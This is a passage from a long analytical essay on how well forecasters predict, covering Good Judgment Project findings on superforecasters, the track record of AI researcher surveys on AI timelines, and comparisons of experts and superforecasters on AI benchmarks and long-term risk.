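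After the first 25 questions had closed, the researchers picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. By then the volunteers had answered only about 15 questions each. On the remaining questions, the two groups' scores differed by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, and the gap lasted for the full two years. Judging from the spread of everyone's overall scores, picking the best and worst hundred perfectly would have given a gap of roughly 0.9, so a few months of results captured more than half of the possible difference. This is the cleanest evidence that skill persists, because the analysis left out the project's top performers, who had received special treatment.

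The scores also had an internal consistency of 0.88, which is roughly the correlation expected between the whole record of 121 questions and another equally long. By the Spearman-Brown formula, scores on any two single questions would then correlate at only about 0.06. Scores on two sets of ten questions would correlate at 0.38, and on two sets of 25 at 0.60. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise organisers who want to find the best forecasters to ask thousands of people at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months. Few public forecasters of AI have a scored record nearly that long.

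A single result can badly mislead, as one question from the first year shows. It asked whether a lethal confrontation would take place in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that the best forecasters began at about 20%, the usual frequency of such events, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the months passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Teams trained in probability scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

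### How long the superforecasters stayed ahead

At the end of the first year, the project named its top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters". It took five from each of the experiment's twelve conditions and put these 60 people in five elite teams of twelve. In the second year, they beat every other group by a wide margin. If their first-year success had been luck, they should have fallen back towards the average, but *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they held their accuracy two years in a row.

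*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) gives more exact figures, taken from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*. Among all the forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next.

These two figures are hard to reconcile if skill alone kept the superforecasters on top. With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.65, only about 27% of the top 2% would still be in the top 2% a year later. The elite teams probably account for much of the difference. Superforecasters could now discuss every question with eleven other excellent forecasters, and they worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question in the second year compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. The lack of regression to the mean is therefore weak evidence that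 their first-year scores contained no luck, since good colleagues and the superforecaster title may have improved their forecasting enough to offset the expected decline.

A planner who hears that someone is a superforecaster should ask under what conditions they earned the label. It is based on how they performed with a team, constant feedback and a stream of short questions, and they may do less well when making predictions alone, for example on a podcast.

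### Teams, training and aggregation

The project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without a training module of about 45 minutes. The module taught them to look for similar past cases, average several estimates and avoid common errors such as overconfidence. These are the average Brier scores in the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts.

| Group | First week of question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
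|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, trained teams scored 0.11 better than untrained individuals, and superforecasters scored another 0.09 better than trained teams. So a little over half of the superforecasters' lead over untrained individuals matches what ordinary volunteers gained from training and teamwork. The rest came from selecting talented people and putting them together, but the study design can't separate those two effects. The scores also don't adjust for which questions people chose to answer. According to Tetlock's summary figures, as reported by Kokotajlo, teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals, and training improved accuracy by 6–11%.

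A later reanalysis, *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each person's underlying ability from their forecasts. Once it controlled for other variables, the effects of teams and training on ability mostly shrank or vanished, and some reversed. It also found that superforecasters differed from everyone else in their habits of strategic responding, which makes it hard to tell what their success consists of. The reanalysis is a serious objection to the claim that a short course makes people better forecasters. It matters less to a planner who only wants to know whether good forecasters stay good, since their high scores persisted whatever the reason.

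The project's winning forecasts came from averaging many people's odds, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019). The team gave less weight to old forecasts and weighted people by their past accuracy or effort, then usually made the result more extreme. The reasoning is that if several people each think an event is 70% likely for different reasons, someone who knew all of their reasons would be more confident than any of them. For example, squaring the odds changes a probability of 70% (odds of 7 to 3) to about 84% (odds of 49 to 9).

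The method beat the simple average of a control group by as much as 60%. However, Kokotajlo heard from one expert that later data suggested the extremizing step had succeeded by chance. Either way, the accuracy of the combined forecast does not show that a single superforecaster would be as accurate.

### Experience and skill

Atanasov and Himmelstein distinguish expertise, which one can find by reading résumés, from forecasting skill, which people have to show by making forecasts that are scored. They rank five kinds of evidence roughly by how closely each is related to accuracy, starting with the closest: past accuracy, agreement with other forecasters, behaviour while forecasting, psychological tests and expertise.

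The Good Judgment Project's data fit this order. The correlation between accuracy and how often people updated their forecasts was 0.49, and for time spent thinking about a question it was 0.30. For both political knowledge and intelligence it was 0.22. Knowledge did help, then, but a planner would learn more from watching how someone works. (The volunteers were mostly well educated and clever, which probably makes the figures for knowledge and intelligence look smaller than they would be among the general public.)

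Tetlock's earlier study of political experts reflected even worse on expertise. Between 1987 and 2003, Tetlock collected professionals' forecasts of events up to five years ahead, such as whether apartheid would end without violence or whether a coup would remove Gorbachev. According to Kokotajlo's summary, many of the experts did worse than chance, and all did worse than simple algorithms, including trend extrapolation. Mellers and colleagues give a milder summary, saying that experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance.

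Some experts did better than others. Tetlock called the less accurate ones hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big idea and are confident in their long-term forecasts. He called the more accurate ones foxes, who combine many small ideas and doubt their ability to predict. This distinction held up poorly in the later tournament, where the Good Judgment Project asked its volunteers which type they resembled and found no significant relationship between their answers and their accuracy. That was a single self-report question, so it doesn't refute the earlier finding, but it makes sounding like a fox a weak reason to believe an AI forecaster.

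### When practice helps

The psychologist James Shanteau argued in 1992 that whether practice makes experts better than novices depends on the task. As Jørgensen explains, experts tend to do well when they can split the problem into parts and when people expect some errors, and badly when the task is unique or requires judging human behaviour. Estimating software has all four features, so we can't tell from Shanteau's list whether estimators should improve with experience. A changing environment and long delays before feedback also make good judgement less likely.

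Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reduced the requirements to two in 2009. As Mellers and colleagues summarise them, the environment must be stable enough for people to learn its patterns, and people must have opportunities to practise. People learn little from practice without prompt, clear feedback. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and gets hundreds of chances a year to correct a bad habit.

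World politics fails much of Shanteau's test, so the persistent differences in accuracy among the tournament's forecasters are surprising. Mellers and colleagues suggest that the tournament itself provided the conditions that politics lacks. Forecasters had an average of 121 questions to practise on, and saw their scores and a leaderboard as questions closed. Mellers and colleagues also found that intelligence was more closely related to accuracy on the first 50 questions than on the last 50 (correlations of 0.22 and 0.10), as one would expect if practice helped less intelligent forecasters catch up.

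Professional intelligence analysts often get no feedback on their accuracy because they tend to make forecasts too vague to score. In one study that Mellers and colleagues cite, analysts were more easily swayed than college students by the way a risky choice was worded, which may reflect bad habits learned on the job.

By these standards, an AI researcher who regularly forecasts next quarter's benchmark scores and checks the results can learn from them. A researcher who has spent thirty years predicting the date of human-level AI may know far more about AI, and that knowledge may well be useful. But the only feedback they have had on that date is that it has not yet passed, so their experience does not amount to thirty years of practice at forecasting it.

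### From one subject to another, and from months to decades

Mellers and colleagues sorted the tournament's questions by region, format and length, and found that people who were good at one kind tended to be good at the others. A single underlying factor explained much of the variation. But all the questions were about politics and economics, and following the news and updating quickly helped on all of them. Whether the skill extends to AI has to be tested separately, and several such tests now have results.

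The tournament can't show whether skill carries over to long-range forecasts, because its questions stayed open for an average of 109 days and a maximum of 418. Within that range, good forecasters had a large advantage. According to Kokotajlo, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. This doesn't show that superforecasters can forecast 30 years ahead as well as others forecast ten.

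The best direct evidence on longer-range forecasts comes from Tetlock's study of political experts, whose accuracy fell towards chance when they predicted about five years ahead. Tetlock concluded that there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond what was "excruciatingly" obvious. If nobody does better than chance that far ahead, a good record on shorter-range questions can't identify who will.

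Some technological trends may be easier to predict than politics. A superforecaster told Kokotajlo that continued falls in the price of computing hardware were fairly easy to forecast, while the appearance of new technologies was very hard. The superforecaster was speculating, but the distinction is useful for AI timelines, which usually depend on both. Growth in computing power over five years may be easier to foresee than politics over the same period, but an invention that makes the extra computing power much more useful may be as hard to foresee as politics.

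More encouraging results come from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million settled contracts with horizons from hours to years, and found that events the markets priced at a given probability happened about that often. The study also found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*. These results describe crowds and don't show that an individual who forecasts well six months ahead will also do well six years ahead. Good calibration is also possible with very little knowledge, since a forecaster who answers 20% to every question is well calibrated if about 20% of the events happen.

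Researchers cannot measure long-range forecasting skill directly until the forecast period ends. If an organiser asked 199 ten-year questions today, the scores would not be complete until late 2036, and some of the forecasters would have retired or changed their methods by then.

Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a shortcut for such cases, which is to score people by how close they are to the consensus of other forecasters instead of to the outcome. If the consensus is 30%, someone who says 35% gets a squared error of 0.0025 and someone who says 60% gets 0.09. The method works when the crowd is roughly right, because the people closest to the consensus are then usually closest to the truth. It fails when the whole crowd is wrong in the same direction. For example, the method would have given Todd a worse score for being less wrong than most about the FrontierMath benchmark.

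## How have AI researchers' own survey forecasts turned out?

The best-known early forecasts by AI researchers were much too optimistic. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. In recent surveys, the largest errors have come from underestimating progress, especially in mathematics, where AI reached milestones decades before the typical researcher expected.

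Famous predictions are a poor sample because people remember the embarrassing ones. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied a collection of 257 AI predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of the 95 to a single year. More than a third of those years fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and they reported that experts' dates looked much like those of lay people. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts later found that this comparison rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. So their study is no evidence that experts know as little as anyone else. It also couldn't show who would turn out to be right, because human-level AI had not arrived.

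### Four rounds of one survey

A better record comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Respondents, who have recently published at leading AI conferences, estimate when AI will be able to do tasks ranging from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. The questions have hardly changed, so the rounds can be compared with one another and with what has happened since.

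The survey also asks about human-level AI in two ways. One question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. As Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, points out, this is a very high bar, since it covers physical tasks as well as intellectual ones. The other question asks when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. For the first three rounds, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give these dates:

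| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| All tasks, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| All tasks, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| All occupations, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Only one date in the table has passed. The 2016 respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2025. Machines could not do so by then, which counts slightly in the respondents' favour.

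More than 1,000 researchers answered the fourth round of the survey in December 2024. By the time AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, AI progress had already outpaced at least one of the forecasts.

### From thousands of answers to one date

In 2023 each person answered questions about four tasks, so each task drew about 250 answers. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half estimated the chance of reaching it within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Either way, each answer gives three points on a curve of probability against time.

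Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, from a family called gamma distributions, to each person's three points. They then averaged the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i gives to reaching the milestone within t years, and n people answered, the combined forecast is

F(t) = (1 ÷ n) × Σ Fᵢ(t)

and the headline date is the year in which F reaches 50%.

The headline date can differ considerably from the typical respondent's. Suppose three researchers put the chance of a milestone within 20 years at 70%, 50% and 0%. The middle researcher's median is 20 years, but the average probability by then is only 40%, so the headline date is later. Firm sceptics therefore have a good deal of influence. When someone answered "never", Grace and colleagues entered 100 million years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that fitting and combining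 the curves involve judgement, so the headline year depends partly on the analysts.

### Why the 2016 forecasts looked accurate

In 2023 the writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the 2016 forecasts with what had happened since. He took the median date for each of 32 milestones and judged, with some difficulty, when AI had first reached it. To him, the researchers seemed to have got it "just right". They had expected AI to write good high-school history essays in 2023 and to play poker at championship level in 2019, and both happened on time. By his count, their forecasts were too early for six milestones and too late for six. The only result outside their 90% range was for the video game Angry Birds, at which AI still could not beat the best human players.

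The dates in Alexander's table make the forecasts look worse than this count does. All six milestones that arrived early had been forecast for 2026. In 2023, a milestone with that forecast date could be counted as early but not yet as late. Of the eleven milestones forecast for 2023 or sooner, none arrived early, two arrived in the forecast year, and nine were late or still outstanding. One of those nine was only half a year late, and the forecast year for another was not yet over.

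The researchers were too optimistic about the tasks they expected soonest and too pessimistic about several they expected to take a decade. These errors roughly cancel in a count of early and late forecasts, but they would have misled anyone deciding which abilities to prepare for first.

The answers were also inconsistent. Respondents who were asked for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of sorting unfamiliar images into categories gave a median answer of 2020. Other respondents, who were asked for the chance of this by 2026, also said 50%. Of the 32 median dates, 15 were exactly ten years away, one of the periods mentioned in the questionnaire.

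### What the 2022 round did to that record

Alexander's second reason for doubt was a summer 2022 survey that asked a mostly new group of researchers the same questions. By the time he checked, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than forecast. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon.

AI had reached some of these milestones before the survey began. Pluribus beat champion poker players in 2019, and all three of Alexander's judges agreed that this met the poker milestone. Researchers surveyed in 2022 expected AI to meet it in 2027. They also expected AI to sort unfamiliar images and write simple Python algorithms in 2025, but Alexander judged that it had done both in 2021. The survey had kept these questions to keep the rounds consistent. Respondents might reasonably have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could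 already do, and so taken the questions to mean something harder.

ChatGPT is a fairer test because it came out three months after the survey closed. The judges ruled that it met five more of the milestones, which the researchers had expected to take five, four, five, ten and nine years. The survey defined a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could build a system to do it in less than a year, so all five were arguably feasible when the researchers answered.

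The researchers were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would master the tasks, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual orders. They again expected AI to master Angry Birds first, and AI again had not mastered it.

Alexander suspects that many respondents are reporting how hard a task sounds. They might answer six years for any task that seems "hard but not impossible," no matter when they are asked. For a task that AI first does in 2022, that answer would look prescient in a 2016 survey but foolish in a 2022 one. Similarly, according to an old joke called Platt's law, human-level AI is always about 30 years away.

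The two survey rounds give this idea some support. Between 2016 and 2022, the median forecast date moved by three years. The movement would have been zero if researchers had kept to their original dates, and six years if they had kept to the same number of years ahead. In 2022, 22 of the 32 median forecasts were exactly five or ten years away. But some of the movement was justified. Researchers had expected AI to beat the best StarCraft players in 2020, and by Alexander's reckoning it still had not by 2022, so they were right to choose a later date.

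The grading is uncertain too. Transcribing speech and turning a video into a 3D scene count as reached in Alexander's table for the 2016 forecasts but as unreached in the table for the 2022 forecasts. Resolving the inconsistency either way would not make the 2022 forecasts accurate, since it doesn't affect the five ChatGPT milestones.

### The famous open problem

The largest errors were in mathematics. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to match top competitors in the Putnam, a very hard undergraduate contest, by 2051 and to prove theorems worthy of top journals by 2066. By 2022 those dates had moved to 2027 and 2037.

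The 2023 round added a harder task, in which AI had to solve one problem from a list of long-standing unsolved problems "without more input from humans". The list could include the Millennium Prize problems (seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize). The combined forecast was 27 years, or 2050, the longest for any of the 39 tasks in the survey. Todd reports that the median in the December 2024 round was about 2054. The difference of about four years could easily be noise, because the 2023 round had only about 250 answers per task.

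According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, on the Navier–Stokes equations that describe how fluids flow, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, the wait was 21 months, while the researchers' median forecast was about 29 years, roughly 17 times as long. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems, so the forecast looks far too late even without the Navier–Stokes result.

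A median does not show how much probability the researchers gave to such an early success. For a rough idea, suppose that the chance of a solution was the same every year, which is the simplest of the gamma curves. With a median of 29 years, the chance of a solution within 21 months (1.75 years) would be

1 − 2^(−1.75 ÷ 29) ≈ 4%

One such result doesn't prove that the researchers were badly calibrated, but eight events in the 2022 round had already happened after they gave each less than a 10% chance. Most of those events came from progress in language models, so they were not independent, but together they make bad luck an unlikely explanation.

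Two details of the wording could change the size of the error. A strict judge might choose a somewhat later date, depending on how much people had helped with the solution. The survey's definition of "feasible" could make the date earlier. If a laboratory could have built the system in less than a year, the task may have been feasible by late 2025, less than a year after the researchers answered.

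Some specialists came closer. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025 gave an 81% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI researchers have also overestimated progress on some tasks. Those overdue in 2023 included folding laundry, phone banking and several video games. Shifting every forecast earlier or later by a fixed number of years would therefore be the wrong correction.

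### How the wording changes the date

In 2023, the two questions about human-level AI produced combined forecasts 69 years apart, 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. In 2022 the gap was 104 years. The answers should be similar because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the questions about tasks and occupations got different answers, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that no major disruption would hold back science. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after respondents had tried to name one of the last jobs machines would be able to do. Thinking about particular jobs may bring obstacles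 to mind. Some respondents may also have been thinking of when employers would use the machines, although the question told them not to.

The other effect of wording is easier to interpret, because Grace and colleagues randomly assigned people to the two versions. Respondents asked to give a year for each fixed probability put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away. Those asked to give a probability for each fixed period put it 34 years away. The headline forecast of 2047 combines these answers, which correspond to about 2040 and about 2057. Grace and colleagues gave both versions equal weight because they don't know which is more accurate.

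So if two surveys differ by 15 years, their respondents may not actually disagree. This also suggests that many respondents had no settled view of the date before taking the survey. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when such AI would arrive.

### Thirteen years in fourteen months

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060. *2022 AI expert survey results*, an early announcement of the 2022 round, described the timeline as about eight years shorter because it compared the time remaining from each survey, which had fallen from 45 years to 37. In the fourteen months before the 2023 survey, the forecast date then moved from 2060 to 2047.

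The obvious cause of a change that large is the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. Too many people answered for chance to explain it. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but that doesn't explain the change either, since respondents from the two original conferences held very similar views to the rest.

Respondents seem to have updated their forecasts in response to events. Among those who gave years for fixed probabilities, the date for automating the job of AI researcher moved about 22 years earlier, while the date for truck drivers hardly changed. This fits a year of great progress in language and programming and less in driving. On average, though, the dates for the 32 narrower tasks moved only one year earlier.

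People who had thought ChatGPT's abilities were five or ten years off had good reason to revise their forecasts. But a planner who relied on the 2022 date would have lost 13 years of expected preparation time in little over a year. The revision also came after the advance that prompted it, so it is evidence that researchers respond to progress, not that they foresee it.

### Who answers, and the authors' replies

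Grace and colleagues chose survey respondents for their publications, not for a record of accurate forecasting, and say that as far as they know the respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting. They argue that people who know the technology and have watched it develop can still make better-informed guesses than most. There is little evidence in the survey that more experience changes the guess, since neither years in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on the forecast date.

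Critics have also objected to the 15% response rate. A comment beneath Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may have ignored the invitation and would have answered differently. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), also by Grace, replies that the rate is normal or better for such a large survey, and that a similar survey by another team got 4%. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end.

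These replies are a fairly good answer to the concern that people worried about AI have skewed the results, but the absence of other researchers matters more for timelines. Grace and colleagues compared 369 people who answered with 589 who didn't. People working in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely, so the survey underrepresents the companies that build the most advanced systems. People in Asia were also less likely to answer, and respondents who had studied there as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than others did. A fully representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date, but these gaps are much too small to explain an error of decades.

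AI Impacts lists inconsistent and unreliable predictions first among the survey's weaknesses, and notes that the answers differ so widely that most respondents must be far from the truth. It argues that the average of many poor guesses can still be good, and that governments have to act on somebody's guess anyway. But averaging can't remove an error that most respondents share, such as the one most researchers made about mathematics.

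The Good Judgment Project improved its average forecasts by giving more weight to people who had been accurate before. This survey has little basis for such weights, because only 45 people answered both the 2016 and 2022 rounds. Its results can show how accurate AI researchers have been as a group, but they provide almost no evidence about which researchers to believe.

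## Did superforecasters or domain experts come closer on AI?

AI experts came closer than superforecasters on the few AI benchmarks where researchers have compared them, though both groups greatly underestimated how fast AI would progress. But superforecasters came closer than experts on climate technology, and the two groups tied across all the subjects in the largest comparison.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

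In August 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform where people earn money by forecasting accurately. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best scores AI would have on four benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years. MATH is a set of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two benchmarks tested vision. These are the forecasts and results for the first year:

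| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising what happens in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU scores were above the forecasters' 90% ranges. The vision forecasts were much closer, and one of them was slightly too high.

The forecasters were partly unlucky with MATH. The record stood at about 7% until Google's Minerva model raised it to 50% on the day the question closed. If Google had published a day later, their forecast of 12.7% would have been an overestimate. But they had also not expected AI to pass 50% until 2025, and that forecast would still have been about three years too late.

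They also had little reason to try hard, since the prizes came to about $20 per person per question. But low effort can't be the whole explanation. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters that Eli Lifland helped lead, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that AI's score by 2026 would be higher than the one it reached in 2022.

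No group of AI researchers had registered forecasts for the first round, so these forecasters could not be compared with them. Steinhardt suspected that most researchers would have done even worse, based on conversations with colleagues and Steinhardt's own surprise at how high the crowd's forecast for 2025 was. Sarma and colleagues cite the contest as finding that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, but the finding about experts rests on anecdotes.

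### An AI researcher goes on record

For the second year, at least one expert made a proper forecast. In July 2022, Steinhardt published predictions for the following June, then scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The record on MATH reached 69.6%, and Steinhardt had given a 41% chance of a lower score. The record on MMLU reached 86.4%, and Steinhardt had given a 66% chance of a lower score. Neither result was a surprise, and the Metaculus crowd did slightly better than Steinhardt.

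The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU, even though they had a month longer than Steinhardt and he had written publicly that their MMLU forecast looked too low.

Steinhardt's forecast was right, but two questions are too few to show that someone is well calibrated. It helps that Steinhardt had also published the reasoning behind the numbers, and most of that reasoning was correct. Steinhardt had expected the gains on MMLU to come mainly from larger general-purpose models, and they did. For MATH, most of the sources of improvement Steinhardt listed did contribute. But Steinhardt had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data, and that a new model could be worse than the old one in some respects.

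A year earlier, Steinhardt had thought experts were worse than the paid forecasters. Steinhardt thinks this changed because the earlier impression came from casual remarks in hallways, while the later forecasts were formal probabilities with a small reward for accuracy. If that is correct, a planner should give more weight to a probability an AI researcher has written down than to one the same person mentions in an interview.

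Public track records of experts leave out some of their inside knowledge, because some of the people who know most can't take part. One forecaster commented beneath Steinhardt's results that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for many months before the public did.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger comparison, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered questions about near-term events, such as benchmark scores in 2024, and long-term ones, such as the chance of human extinction by 2100.

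The tournament had four stages, during which people could revise their forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants began alone and then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts. Later, each group of superforecasters merged with a group of experts to debate their differences. The institute offered prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030. For questions about later years, it rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say, and it also rewarded persuasive arguments.

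The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Comments beneath it suggest some reasons. One participant said that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another commenter said that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters had dropped out. The organisers were disappointed that so few people were persuaded, but this kept the two groups' forecasts distinct enough to compare.

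Steinhardt made a provisional comparison in 2023, before the answers were known. The tournament's benchmark questions were about 2024, so Steinhardt used a newer Metaculus forecast as a stand-in for the truth. If a forecaster's distribution is well calibrated, the result should land above its 95th percentile about 5% of the time. Metaculus gave these chances of that happening:

| Forecaster | MATH | MMLU |
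|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Steinhardt | 7% | no forecast |

The AI experts looked better than the superforecasters but were still overconfident. Their median forecast for MATH was 80%, close to Steinhardt's 80.7%, but their 95th percentile was a score of 95%, compared with his 97.5%. Steinhardt attributed the difference to his practice with calibration. The experts seem to have known enough about AI to make a good central estimate but lacked a forecaster's skill at setting a wide enough range.

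### Four results that surprised both groups

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four of the AI questions. One was about QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, and another was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

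| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The AI experts gave every outcome at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did, and almost four times the probability for the Olympiad outcome.

The Olympiad result was also the biggest surprise for both groups. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* describes a model that worked under the same rules as the students, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no internet or tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. A loose definition of the milestone therefore can't explain why the forecasters were surprised.

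The AI experts came closer than the superforecasters on the Olympiad question, but both groups were far off. The experts' Brier score was about 0.84 and the superforecasters' about 0.95, while a 50% guess would have earned a better score of 0.25. A government that had planned around the experts' 8.6% would have been nearly as unprepared as one that had planned around the superforecasters' 2.3%.

### Why the groups tied overall

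Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and it was not statistically significant.

That fits with the AI results because the domain experts were different people on different questions. The AI experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but the climate experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the climate experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the climate experts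 0.60 million.

In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. The experts were more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, but less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow. The AI experts may therefore have done well partly because people tend to expect a lot from their own field, and AI happened to progress quickly. Steinhardt's reasoning suggests that luck isn't the full explanation, but it comes from one person who was not among the tournament's experts.

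The AI benchmarks were also a small part of the total. As an illustration, treat the four AI results as yes-or-no questions. The superforecasters' average Brier score is then 0.82 and the AI experts' is 0.58. To make up this deficit, the superforecasters would need a lead of only about 0.03 on each of the other 34 questions. They could get that by saying 5% where the experts said 18% about things that didn't happen. (The institute used a different scoring method, so this shows how a tie could arise and does not reproduce its calculation.)

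Many of the questions concerned unlikely events, such as the use of dangerous weapons, or quantities that change slowly. Very simple rules are hard to beat on such questions. The average superforecaster or expert did not beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that predicted the current trend would continue. But a no-change rule would have done very badly on MATH, because it would have predicted that the score would stay at about 50%.

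Forecasting still took some skill. The institute also asked educated members of the public the same questions, and they scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

Combining forecasts helped more than choosing between the groups. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, and they did not beat trend extrapolation. Most participants underestimated AI, and combining their forecasts could not correct that shared error.

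### Near-term accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The institute had hoped to use the near-term questions to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about the risks from AI.

Accuracy on the 38 questions did not help settle the disagreement. The correlations between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

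The correlations are too imprecise to rule out a weak relationship between forecasting skill and beliefs about risk. If 169 people had scores on both, the 95% margin of error around a correlation near zero would be about 0.15 either way, and with 100 people it would be about 0.20. Short records also make real relationships look weaker. In the Good Judgment Project, two ten-question records from the same forecasters would correlate at about 0.38. If the tournament's scores were that noisy, a true correlation of 0.25 between skill and beliefs about risk would appear as only about 0.15.

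A planner worried about AI would also want a narrower test, because these accuracy scores covered nuclear weapons, biological weapons and energy as well as AI. The people best at forecasting hydrogen prices may have no special insight into AI. Even a strong correlation would show only which beliefs good near-term forecasters hold, not whether those beliefs are right.

In the tournament, the people who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of every kind of catastrophic risk. Scoring people by their closeness to the consensus, the shortcut that Atanasov and Himmelstein describe, might therefore have favoured the less worried forecasters, whereas scoring them by results favoured neither side.

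### Few questions and few AI experts

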